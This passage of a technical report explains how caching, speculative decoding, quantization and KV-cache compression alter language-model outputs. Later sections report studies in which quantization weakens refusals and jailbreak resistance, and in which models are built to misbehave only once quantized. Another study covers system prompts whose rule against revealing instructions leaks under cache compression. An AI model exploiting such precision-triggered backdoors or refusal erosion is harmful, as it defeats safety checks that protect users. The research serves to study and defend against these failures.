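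Caching still creates a practical problem, because the answer depends on what the server did earlier. When Patodiya restored the cache to a known state, the cached runs repeated exactly. Customers can't see or reset that state on a shared server, so a failure in an agent may disappear when its developer replays the same request, even if the developer logged everything correctly. People who run their own server have more control. For example, they can switch off the second cache, of whole conversations, that llama.cpp has kept by default since October 2025. Results changed between two cached runs on 31 of 80 tasks with this second cache on, but on only one with it off. Switching it off raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, compared with 0.871 seconds for recomputing every prompt.

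These experiments used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one type of consumer GPU, so the percentages may not carry over to a large commercial service. Other users' requests constantly change what a commercial server holds in its cache, so Patodiya expects more dependence on history there but did not measure it.

### Why exact speculative decoding preserves the distribution

Speculative decoding saves time because a large model can check several tokens in one pass, in about the time it takes to generate one. A small draft model first proposes the tokens. The large model, called the target, then computes its own probabilities at each position.

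Let p be the target model's distribution for the next token and q the draft model's. The draft model samples a token x from q, and the engine accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If the engine rejects x, it samples a replacement from the positive part of p − q, scaled to sum to one. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) credits this exact procedure to a 2023 paper by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias.

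A token x can come out in two ways, as an accepted proposal or as a replacement:

$$\Pr(x) = q(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) + \Pr(\text{reject})\,\frac{\max(0,\, p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_y \max(0,\, p(y)-q(y))}.$$

The first term equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding it up over all tokens gives the chance of acceptance, so

$$\Pr(\text{reject}) = 1 - \sum_y \min(p(y), q(y)) = \sum_y \max(0,\, p(y)-q(y)),$$

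where the last step uses the fact that p sums to one. This is the same as the denominator in the first formula, and the two cancel. What remains is min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which is always p(x).

Take three tokens with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1):

| Token | Target p | Draft q | Chance of acceptance | Proposed and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
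| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes B too often, so the engine rejects 40% of those proposals, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all cases. Only A has a positive p − q, so every replacement is an A, and A's probability rises from 0.4 to the target model's 0.6.

When the draft proposes several tokens, the engine applies the rule from left to right. At the first rejection, it inserts the replacement and discards the remaining proposals. If it accepts all of them, it samples one more token from the target's distribution, which the same pass has already computed. At temperature 0, the engine accepts a proposal only if it is the target's most likely token.

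A worse draft model slows the service because the engine rejects more proposals, but it does not change the output distribution. A provider could therefore replace its draft model without causing a silent change. The text for a given seed might still change, because the engine would use its random numbers differently.

### Relaxed acceptance rules

The proof depends on the exact acceptance rule, but an engine can run faster by accepting more proposals. If an operator raises the acceptance probability to min(1, 2p/q), the engine in the example accepts every proposal, since even B has 2 × 0.3/0.5 = 1.2. The output distribution becomes the small model's, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so B is now the most likely token and the target model has no influence on this token.

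Published rules are more careful than this. Khan and R mention one that accepts the target model's second choice when its top two tokens are close, and another that allows mismatches up to a fixed limit. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares relaxed rules on Llama 3.1 8B with a 1-billion-parameter draft model. With the exact rule, Llama scored 74.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 37.3% on INCLUDE, a test of knowledge in many languages. With a rule based on min-p, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, it scored 74.2% and 43.2% at one setting and 76.8% and 37.7% at another. On the two other benchmarks, scores were no lower with the min-p rule than with the exact rule.

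The INCLUDE score rose from 37.3% to 43.2% at one setting but only to 37.7% at the other, so the larger gain looks more like noise than a real improvement. The results still show that a provider could adopt this rule, test it on standard benchmarks and see no loss, even though the model's output distribution had changed. A relaxed rule is an approximation, like quantization, and is worth asking about, because a provider can say it uses speculative decoding without saying whether the rule is relaxed.

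### Rounding in the checking step

Even with the exact rule, checking five positions at once uses different kernels from generating one token. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that processing the last five tokens of a text together shifts logits by up to about 0.1, even without a draft model.

Khan and R measured the effect on text at temperature 0. When the engine checked four proposed tokens per pass, 32% of 150 answers differed from ordinary decoding within 64 tokens, and 60% did within 128. If the risk per token stayed the same, fewer than one in a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens would match. Answers changed for 41% of school mathematics problems and 81% of easy science questions, where near-ties were more common.

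Koziev and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that rounding is the cause. They tested Orthrus, a system that drafts and checks tokens within one model and whose developers call it strictly lossless. On 1,190 prompts at temperature 0, its text matched that of ordinary decoding 45% of the time in bf16, 87% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision) and 100% in FP32. In bf16, the match rate was 88% for correcting English grammar and 12% for writing English stories, where many continuations are about equally good. The researchers found no systematic drop in benchmark scores.

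These changes are hard to repair afterward. Khan and R made the engine recompute a token in a single-token pass whenever the top two candidates were close, but 58 of 100 answers still differed, compared with 61 without the repair. The recomputation relied on KV cache entries written by the multi-token passes, which also contained rounding differences. Rewriting those entries removed all the differences but needed 7.2 model passes per token, which defeats the purpose because ordinary decoding needs only one.

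Padding every pass to the same width with dummy tokens worked better. The output was then identical with and without proposals on all 100 prompts, at 0.75 passes per token, but it differed from ordinary decoding on 66 of them. A provider that adopted this design would change many temperature-0 answers once, but could then turn speculation on and off without changing them again.

At higher temperatures, rounding should matter less, because a tiny change in probabilities rarely changes a random draw. *Lossless but Not Free* compared about 9,200 tokens from speculative decoding with as many from ordinary sampling and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared. A sample that size can rule out a serious fault but could easily miss a small shift in token frequencies.

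### Faulty implementations

Some differences come from bugs, which are easy to introduce when speculative decoding runs on batches. The engine may accept four proposed tokens for one request and only one for another, so the texts in a batch grow at different speeds. It has to keep track of each token's position, its entry in the KV cache and which other tokens it can attend to. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes errors in this tracking in two published implementations, both of which had reported competitive speeds. Given "The weather today is", one repeated "not" over and over, and the other began with markers for unknown words.

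Where an output first goes wrong helps identify the fault. One implementation diverged from correct decoding almost from the first token, which pointed to wrong positions. The other began correctly, then fell into repetition as its cache became misaligned. ROUGE, a common score that counts overlapping words, can miss such failures because repetitive text still shares words with the right answer. After the researchers corrected the tracking of positions and the cache, between 90.8% and 97.3% of outputs matched ordinary decoding exactly, and they attribute the remaining mismatches to rounding. Current versions of vLLM and SGLang store the cache in a layout that avoids the alignment problem, though they still have to track positions correctly. Commercial services have also had sampling faults, including a faulty top-k operation at Anthropic and a constrained-sampling bug at OpenAI.

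*SpecPilot* (2026), which describes an automated search for faster speculative decoding, points out that the two obvious tests fail to distinguish faults from harmless rounding. A test that requires identical text rejects correct systems, and a test of task accuracy misses faulty ones. A better clue is the gap in log probability between the two competing tokens where the texts first differ. In *SpecPilot*'s comparison of a standard speculative system with ordinary decoding, this gap never exceeded 0.232. If the target model runs its checks in lower precision, tokens can change even where the gap is large.

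Customers can use the same clue if their provider returns log probabilities for the top few tokens. They can find the first token at which two temperature-0 answers differ and check the gap between the top two candidates there. In Patodiya's data for 4-bit weights, caching flipped 22 of 90 tokens with a gap between 0.1 and 0.3, 4 of 629 with a gap between 1 and 3, and none of the 8,038 with a larger gap. A flip at a gap above 3 would therefore suggest a cause other than caching.

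## How quantization changes outputs

Quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits, can shrink it to less than a third of its original size. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes a model with 375 billion parameters that takes up 706 GiB in bf16, 364 GiB in 8-bit and 214 GiB in 4-bit.

### Rounding a row of weights

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and gives each row of weights a scale, which is the size of one step. The scale is the row's largest weight, ignoring signs, divided by 7. The operator divides each weight by its row's scale and stores the result, rounded to a whole number. To use the weights, the chip multiplies the stored numbers by the scale.

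Suppose a token's logit comes from the weights (0.70, 0.33, −0.24, 0.16) and the input (1, 2, 1, −1). The logit is 0.70 + 0.66 − 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.96. The scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1, so quantization does this:

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error | Input | Effect on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 2 | −0.06 |
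| −0.24 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.04 | 1 | +0.04 |
| 0.16 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.04 | −1 | −0.04 |

The effects add up to −0.06, which lowers the logit to 0.90. A competing token has the weights (0.28, 0.24, 0.12, −0.04). These are all exact multiples of its scale, 0.04, so its logit stays at 0.92. The first token led by 0.04 before quantization and trails by 0.02 afterward, so at temperature 0 the model now picks the competing token.

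One unusually large weight, called an outlier, makes the rounding coarser for the whole row. If the first weight were 2.10 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 0.3, and the other three weights would become 0.30, −0.30 and 0.30. Most schemes therefore divide a row into small groups, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. The extra scales take up space. A common 4-bit format needs a total of 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 weights, and 5 bits with groups of 32.

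The simplest quantization method rounds each weight to the nearest step. Other methods use sample text, called calibration data, to find which rounding errors matter most. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. AWQ protects the weights that multiply the largest inputs.

### Weights and activations

If an operator quantizes only the weights, the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying. This saves memory and the time needed to read the weights, but the multiplication itself is no faster. To speed that up as well, the operator also has to quantize the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Activations depend on the prompt, so the engine has to compute their scales while it runs or rely on scales fixed beforehand from calibration data. (Operators can also quantize the KV cache, which is a separate choice.)

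Fixed scales are risky in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The 375-billion-parameter model sends each token through 8 of the 192 experts in a layer. An expert that receives few calibration tokens may get a scale that is too small, and the engine would then cut off its largest inputs in real use. The developers avoided this by sending every calibration token through every expert, which made the steps for small values coarser.

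*K2-Horizon* also compares three versions of the model with the same 4-bit weights. With 4-bit activations, the average score over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points. With 8-bit activations it fell by 0.07, and with 16-bit activations it rose by 0.75. The paper attributes the loss to the 4-bit activations. This is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run, and the 0.75-point gain suggests that chance alone can produce a difference of this size. The developers released the version with 4-bit activations anyway, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips do fast 4-bit multiplication only if both inputs have 4 bits.

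### The formats in use

Four formats are common in production:

| Format | Values before scaling | Scale | Total bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (the E4M3 variant) | Floating point, with 4 significant binary digits | Varies; for example, one per block of 128 × 128 weights | About 8 |
| INT4 | 16 evenly spaced whole numbers | One per group, often of 32 to 128 weights | About 4.1 to 5 |
| MXFP4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives | A power of two for every 32 weights | 4.25 |
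| NVFP4 | Same as MXFP4 | An FP8 number for every 16 weights, and one FP32 number per tensor | 4.5 |

MXFP4 and NVFP4 differ only in their scales, but this can affect accuracy. If the best scale for a group is 0.18, MXFP4 has to use either 0.125, which cuts off the largest weights, or 0.25, which makes all the steps coarser. NVFP4 can get much closer to 0.18. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 10% between the two formats, and reduces it to less than 1% with two changes to how MXFP4 handles errors and scales. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026), MXFP4 did best on two of the six models tested and NVFP4 did best on the others. The rounding method could matter as much as the format, so a host that says only "4-bit" leaves out important details about both.

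A host that serves a model in low precision may be serving it as the developer released it. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with most of its weights in INT4. Other developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team and Meta, have published official FP8 versions of some models alongside 16-bit ones. For those models, a customer needs to know which version the host uses and which one produced the published benchmark scores.

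### Accuracy, reasoning and agent tasks

FP8 usually has little or no effect on a large model's accuracy, while 4-bit formats can seriously reduce a small model's accuracy. The K2-Horizon developers tested their low-precision releases on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points. Q4_K_M is a popular 4-bit setting of GGUF, the file format that the llama.cpp engine uses.

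| Parameters | FP8 | NVFP4 | Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 billion | +0.1 | −0.6 | not released |
| 36 billion | +0.4 | not released | +0.3 |
| 32 billion | +0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| 7 billion | −1.2 | not released | −2.1 |
| 3.7 billion | not released | not released | −6.9 |
| 0.9 billion | not released | not released | −5.3 |

The small gains are probably noise, and some of the small losses may be too. NVFP4 lowered scores more on an older 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that this model averaged 78.9% on four benchmarks in 16 bits, 78.7% in FP8 and between 74.0% and 75.6% in NVFP4, depending on the rounding method.

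Quantization can harm mathematical reasoning more, because one wrong step can make a long solution wrong. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and reports losses of up to 69.81% in its harder settings. Larger models have lost much less. On the 2026 AIME, the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored 94.4% in bf16, 95.1% in FP8 and 93.6% in NVFP4.

These benchmarks use short prompts, and there is less evidence about long ones. *Mix-Quant* (2026) found that running Qwen3-8B entirely in NVFP4 could substantially reduce accuracy on agent tasks with long contexts. Using NVFP4 only during prefill, with more precise arithmetic during decode, recovered much of the lost accuracy. A provider that tests a 4-bit model only on short questions could therefore miss the loss that matters most to customers with long documents or long-running agents.

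Results for other agent tasks are mixed. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), the official FP8 versions of two Qwen3 models did slightly better than the originals, while Meta's FP8 version of Llama 4 Maverick did worse. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found no measurable difference between the bf16 and 4-bit versions of three Qwen 3.5 models. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the uncertainty range for the 4-billion-parameter model ran from a 1.3-point loss to a 17.3-point gain. A 9-billion-parameter model in 4 bits was smaller, faster and more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model in bf16, so someone with limited memory may do better with a quantized model that has more parameters.

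### Answer flips under a stable average

Quantization can change many of a model's answers without changing its benchmark score. If it turns 400 right answers wrong and 400 wrong answers right, the score stays the same. These changed answers are called flips. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting them after finding that most quantization methods kept accuracy within 1% but changed many individual answers.

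In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two of Cloudflare's Clef models, which choose one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 public questions. The Q4_K_M version of the larger, 27-billion-parameter model got only six fewer questions right than the original, a drop of 0.02 percentage points, but 1,000 of its answers were different. Of these, 436 changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

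If each of the 866 changes between right and wrong were a coin toss, the net change would have a standard deviation of √866, or about 29 answers, so a net loss of six is consistent with no loss of accuracy. With the NVFP4 version of the same model, 762 answers went from right to wrong and 560 went from wrong to right, a net loss of 202. That is far more than chance would explain, since the standard deviation would be about 36.

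Some flips would have happened without quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this baseline variation on 2,400 questions by restarting servers with identical settings:

| Comparison | Flips, 9-billion model | Flips, 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, bf16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, any of three formats | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| 8-bit GGUF against bf16 | 21 | 25 |
| FP8 against bf16 | 51 | 39 |
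| Q4_K_M against bf16 | 139 | 84 |
| NVFP4 against bf16 | 139 | 136 |

Both 4-bit formats changed outputs by clearly more than the baseline variation, but the change from 8-bit GGUF was close to that of the noisiest restart. The NVFP4 versions had the noisiest restarts, so anyone comparing an NVFP4 model with its original should restart both servers several times.

Flips mostly affect close calls, as in the example with two logits. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this in reward models, which score answers for use in training. Let m be the gap between two scores and σ the typical size of the error that quantization adds to that gap. If the error follows a normal distribution, the probability of a flip is

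$$\Pr(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 16% for a gap of one σ, 2.3% for two and 0.1% for three. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips occurred at gaps below two σ. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. For one 4-bit judge it predicted flips in 23.6% of cases, but 37.6% flipped.

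Clef's smaller model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and these questions accounted for 98% of the FP8 flips and 86% of the NVFP4 flips. The original model is also least reliable on these questions, which helps explain why so many flips cancel out. An operator may still care about these flips, because someone whose application was approved yesterday and rejected today isn't helped by an opposite change in someone else's case.

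Changing the rounding method may not help with the most affected inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found that their errors on the same texts were strongly correlated (0.82 on average).

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Quantization can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without lowering its quality scores much. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while quality improved or stayed within two points of the original. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. No GGUF version at Q4_K_M or higher precision changed refusals by more than 3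 points, according to the language model that judged the answers.

Quantization can also make a model comply with fewer harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, partly on 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them in its original form and 34.8% in 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time in its original form and 24.2% in 4 bits. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

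Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would cause the same change. Shuffling the rounding errors within each group, or replacing them with random noise, gave an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error moved both models in the opposite direction, although neither result was significant on its own. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which would explain why earlier audits disagreed. It also means that a safety test of one 4-bit version is weak evidence of how another will behave. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, produced no significant change in either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, and neither did any 8-bit version after correction for multiple tests.

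A general quality check can miss changes in how a model responds to jailbreaks. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error from quantizing Llama-3.2-3B, the probabilities the model gave to ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Attackers can also exploit quantization. Egashira and colleagues, whom Kaya cites, built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized.

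Several methods try to restore or protect safety behavior. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches a model after quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) makes safety part of the quantization objective, arguing that patching needs extra curated data and gives up some of the efficiency that quantization was meant to provide. During quantization, *Q-realign* (2026) repairs safety behavior lost through earlier fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). It did this for a 7-billion-parameter model in under 40 minutes on one consumer GPU. An operator that uses any of these methods still has to test the resulting model, since none of them restores the original weights.

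### Broken models in public registries

Some quantized models don't work at all. In August 2026, Patodiya (*Broken on Arrival*) tested 305 downloadable versions of models that can write code from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. They covered every eligible version of 8 GB or less in 15 model lines. Each version first attempted 15 easy programming tasks. If a version did very badly but higher-precision versions of the same model worked, it then attempted a full set of 164.

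Seven versions, or 2.3%, were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were among the 48 tested 2-bit and 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They didn't crash or report an error. One 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered a simple request with a fluent introduction and the first lines of a function, but left out the code needed to perform the task.

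Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so those files were not corrupted. Their makers had quantized them without calibration data. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, calibration raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four broken levels, but helped much less at the fourth. The same method did not break the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, so it does not always cause a failure. The cause of the other two failures, both in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, is unknown.

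Patodiya also tested 22 files that volunteers had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two completed only 16 and 18 tasks because they lacked a prompt template. With the right template, they completed 98 and 101.

The count of seven is a minimum, because the test covered only programming and did not count models that did badly at every precision. Still, the failures were concentrated in very small, heavily compressed models, and the results provide little evidence about commercial services. A matching checksum can confirm that a downloaded model is the file its maker published, but not that the model works. Checking that requires a test, and Patodiya's takes about 30 seconds per model.

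### Whether large laboratories quantize after launch

When a model's answers seem to get worse, users often suspect that the company has quantized it to save money. There is no public evidence that a large laboratory has quantized a closed model after launch without saying so, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made specific denials. When users complained about Claude 3 in April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and that the temperature had not changed (Willison, 2024). In September 2025, Anthropic again denied deliberately lowering quality and blamed bugs (Willison, 2025). Willison also recorded a June 2025 denial by OpenAI's Ted Sanders that covered more than the cheaper o3. Sanders said that OpenAI never silently changed models in its API, apart from one alias.

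Outsiders cannot directly check the companies' denials. Even if the weights file is unchanged, the model could still be quantized, because an inference engine can convert weights to lower precision as it loads them and quantize activations as it runs.

User complaints are also poor evidence of quantization. A careful conversion of a large model to FP8 would probably change too little for users to notice, so a sudden, obvious decline is more likely to have another cause, such as a bug or lower reasoning effort. For the same reason, a lack of complaints does not show that a provider has kept the same precision.

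## How compressing the KV cache changes outputs

The KV cache holds keys and values for every earlier token in a conversation, and it can outgrow the model's weights. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, and each of these is a list of 128 two-byte numbers. One token therefore takes up

$$36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 147{,}456\ \text{bytes} = 144\ \text{KiB},$$

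where the first 2 counts keys and values and the second counts bytes. As Chatterjee (2026) notes in *PACE*, that comes to 14.7 GB at 100,000 tokens and 147 GB at a million. The weights take up only about 16 GB.

All users share one copy of the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own KV cache, except that prefix caching lets conversations with an identical beginning share the cache for that part. If a provider halves the size of each cache, it can hold about twice as many long conversations on the same chips.

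### How compression works

Cache quantization rounds keys and values to fewer bits, as weight quantization does with weights. Every token stays in the cache, but an outlier can make smaller numbers round to zero. With the simple 4-bit scheme used earlier for weights, part of a key such as (14.0, 0.9, −0.6, 0.3) gets a scale of 2 and becomes (7, 0, 0, 0). KIVI, a well-known method, avoids much of this loss by giving each position within the key vector its own scale.

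Token eviction deletes the keys and values of whole tokens. The operator sets a budget, such as 2,048 tokens, and the engine keeps the tokens it ranks highest. Methods differ in how they rank them:

| Method | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few and the most recent |
| H2O | Those that have received the most attention so far, plus recent ones |
| SnapKV | Those that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt |
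| TOVA | Those that receive the most attention from the last token |
| K-Norm | Those with the smallest keys, which tend to attract more attention |

Merging combines several tokens' entries into one, for example by averaging them, which blurs the differences between them. Low-rank projection keeps every token but shortens its key and value lists. An engine might multiply each 128-number key by a fixed matrix to get 32 numbers, which saves three quarters of the space used for keys. This loses little information if the keys vary mainly in a few directions.

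With a sliding window, a layer attends only to the most recent tokens, so the engine can discard that layer's cached keys and values for older tokens. Some layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b have a window of 128 tokens, according to Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*. Its other layers attend to the whole context.

The gpt-oss windows are part of the model, so a host that uses them is serving it as OpenAI intended. Adding a window to a model trained without one is an approximation, and so are the eviction methods in the table. Other models learn to compress during training. *AbridgeKV* (2026) trains a model to condense its reasoning into special "pause" tokens. But training does not guarantee good results. When *AbridgeKV* retrained an earlier method of this kind, the method's accuracy on long mathematics problems was 10 points below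 that of a model with a full cache.

### Lost instructions

A prompt often contains several instructions, and eviction can delete most of one while leaving another nearly intact. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested the five methods in the table on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. As the methods evicted more tokens, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others. With StreamingLLM, for example, Llama 3 almost always followed instructions about language under light compression, but quickly got worse at following them under heavier compression.

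The researchers then turned the prompts into two-part system prompts. The first part, the defense, told the model not to reveal its instructions, and the second, the directive, was an IFEval instruction. They compressed only the system prompt, then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions.

The models generally kept following the directive even under heavy compression, but they also began to reveal it. Leakage rose with compression and then fell, because the models eventually lost too much of the directive to repeat it. A provider that tested only ordinary requests could conclude that compression had done no harm.

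The order of the instructions explains much of this. If a 100-token defense comes before a 300-token directive and StreamingLLM keeps half of the tokens, it keeps the first 4 and the last 196, or 4% of the defense and 65% of the directive. SnapKV also favors later instructions, because it uses the last few tokens of the prompt to choose what to keep. When the researchers put the directive first, the models stopped following it much sooner as compression increased.

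Deleting tokens evenly from the two parts is not enough, because some tokens matter more than others. K-Norm came closest to even deletion, but it still caused a lot of leakage and made the models worse at following the directive.

Chen, Geh and colleagues tested two remedies. One, "fair eviction", gives each instruction a share of the budget in proportion to its length, so the example would keep 50 tokens of the defense and 150 of the directive. The other protects a few key words of the defense from eviction. They measured the benefit by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on Llama 3 and 0.18 on Qwen, but H2O by only 0.01 and 0.02.

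Both remedies require knowing where each instruction begins and ends, which is difficult for a provider serving other people's prompts. The experiments compressed a fixed prompt in advance, so they don't show how quickly instructions disappear when an engine evicts tokens throughout a conversation.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models fill much of the cache with their own chains of thought. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) first had Qwen3-8B reason with a full cache. They then compressed the stored reasoning with ten eviction methods and one quantization method, and had the model write its answer. The eviction methods could keep only 256 tokens. A language model judged whether each written solution was sound. These are some of the results on three years of AIME problems:

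| Cache | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 67.4% | 4.5% |
| SnapKV, 256 tokens | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| StreamingLLM, 256 tokens | 20.0% | 23.5% |

SnapKV kept enough of the cache to recover many answers, but the model often wrote faulty solutions for them. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the written solution to check the answer.

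This experiment gave the model a finished chain of thought, which probably made the answer easy to recover. Compressing the cache with SnapKV while the model was still reasoning about the 2026 AIME problems reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 26.7%, and none of the correct answers under compression had flawed reasoning. In normal use, the main effect of such aggressive eviction may therefore be wrong answers, which an ordinary benchmark can detect.

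KIVI did less well on RULER, a test with questions about facts scattered through 32,000 tokens. At 2 bits, its accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 78.9% for the full cache. KIVI keeps every token, but the stored numbers can be too coarse for the model to find the right one.

Milder eviction is less damaging. *Random Attention* (2026) found that deleting reasoning tokens at random, at about 4× compression, worked about as well as the best ranking methods, as long as the engine protected the prompt from deletion. Some tokens are still essential. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that evicting a small number of unusually large values sent models into repetitive loops.

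### Long agent sessions

During an agent session, the engine has to delete cache entries before anyone knows which ones later steps will need. Chatterjee tested this with coding sessions of 100,000 tokens. Early steps defined class names, fees and a rounding rule, many steps about unrelated code followed, and the last steps required programs that used the definitions. Qwen3-8B's cache could hold only 2,048 tokens, about 2% of the session.

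With H2O, the programs passed 42% of the hidden tests, and the failures were often because the rounding details were gone. With SnapKV, they passed 3% in a separate set of five sessions. SnapKV scores tokens by the current prompt, so it evicted the definitions as soon as the agent moved on to an unrelated step. The model then wrote well-formed code with invented names, so the failure would be easy to miss in a quick look at the output.

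Chatterjee's own system, PACE, uses the agent's plan to protect tokens that later steps will need. It also renumbers the remaining tokens so that the model treats old definitions as close to the current step. With both methods, the agent's programs passed 97% of the tests, compared with 63% with protection alone. Without renumbering, accuracy fell from 93% to 64% as the definitions moved from 2,000 to 90,000 tokens back, even though the cache still held them.

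These results come from a very small budget, and PACE needs a plan that states which earlier steps matter. Removing text that an agent no longer needs can be harmless or even helpful. *Contexture* (2026) evicts old tool output, such as the contents of files. Across eight configurations and three levels of load, average accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the worst loss was 3.7 points. (The Claude Code bug of March 2026 also made an agent lose earlier reasoning, but it removed text from the request and had nothing to do with cache compression.)

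### Refusals

Cache quantization can make some models comply with harmful requests they previously refused. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) stored the cache in fewer bits without changing the weights, and measured the share of refusals that turned into compliance across eleven models. At 4 bits, the share was 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.2% for Mistral-7B and 90.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-2-9B kept most of its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits.

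The Mistral result is more worrying for a provider because a standard quality check could have missed the change. Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. Qwen broke down more generally, and almost any test would have revealed it. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already about 1,800 times higher, and the share of IFEval prompts it followed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

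Qwen also lost refusals with an 8-bit cache. Using vLLM, Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 7.1% with the E4M3 variant of FP8 and 30.3% with E5M2, which has one fewer bit of precision. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* warns of accuracy loss on Qwen2.5 models and attributes it to very large values in the last layer's cache. For refusals, Xu and colleagues found that the first layer mattered most. Keeping the first two layers' cache in 16 bits reduced the loss of refusals with a 4-bit cache from 90.3% to 1.9% and needed only 7% more cache memory.

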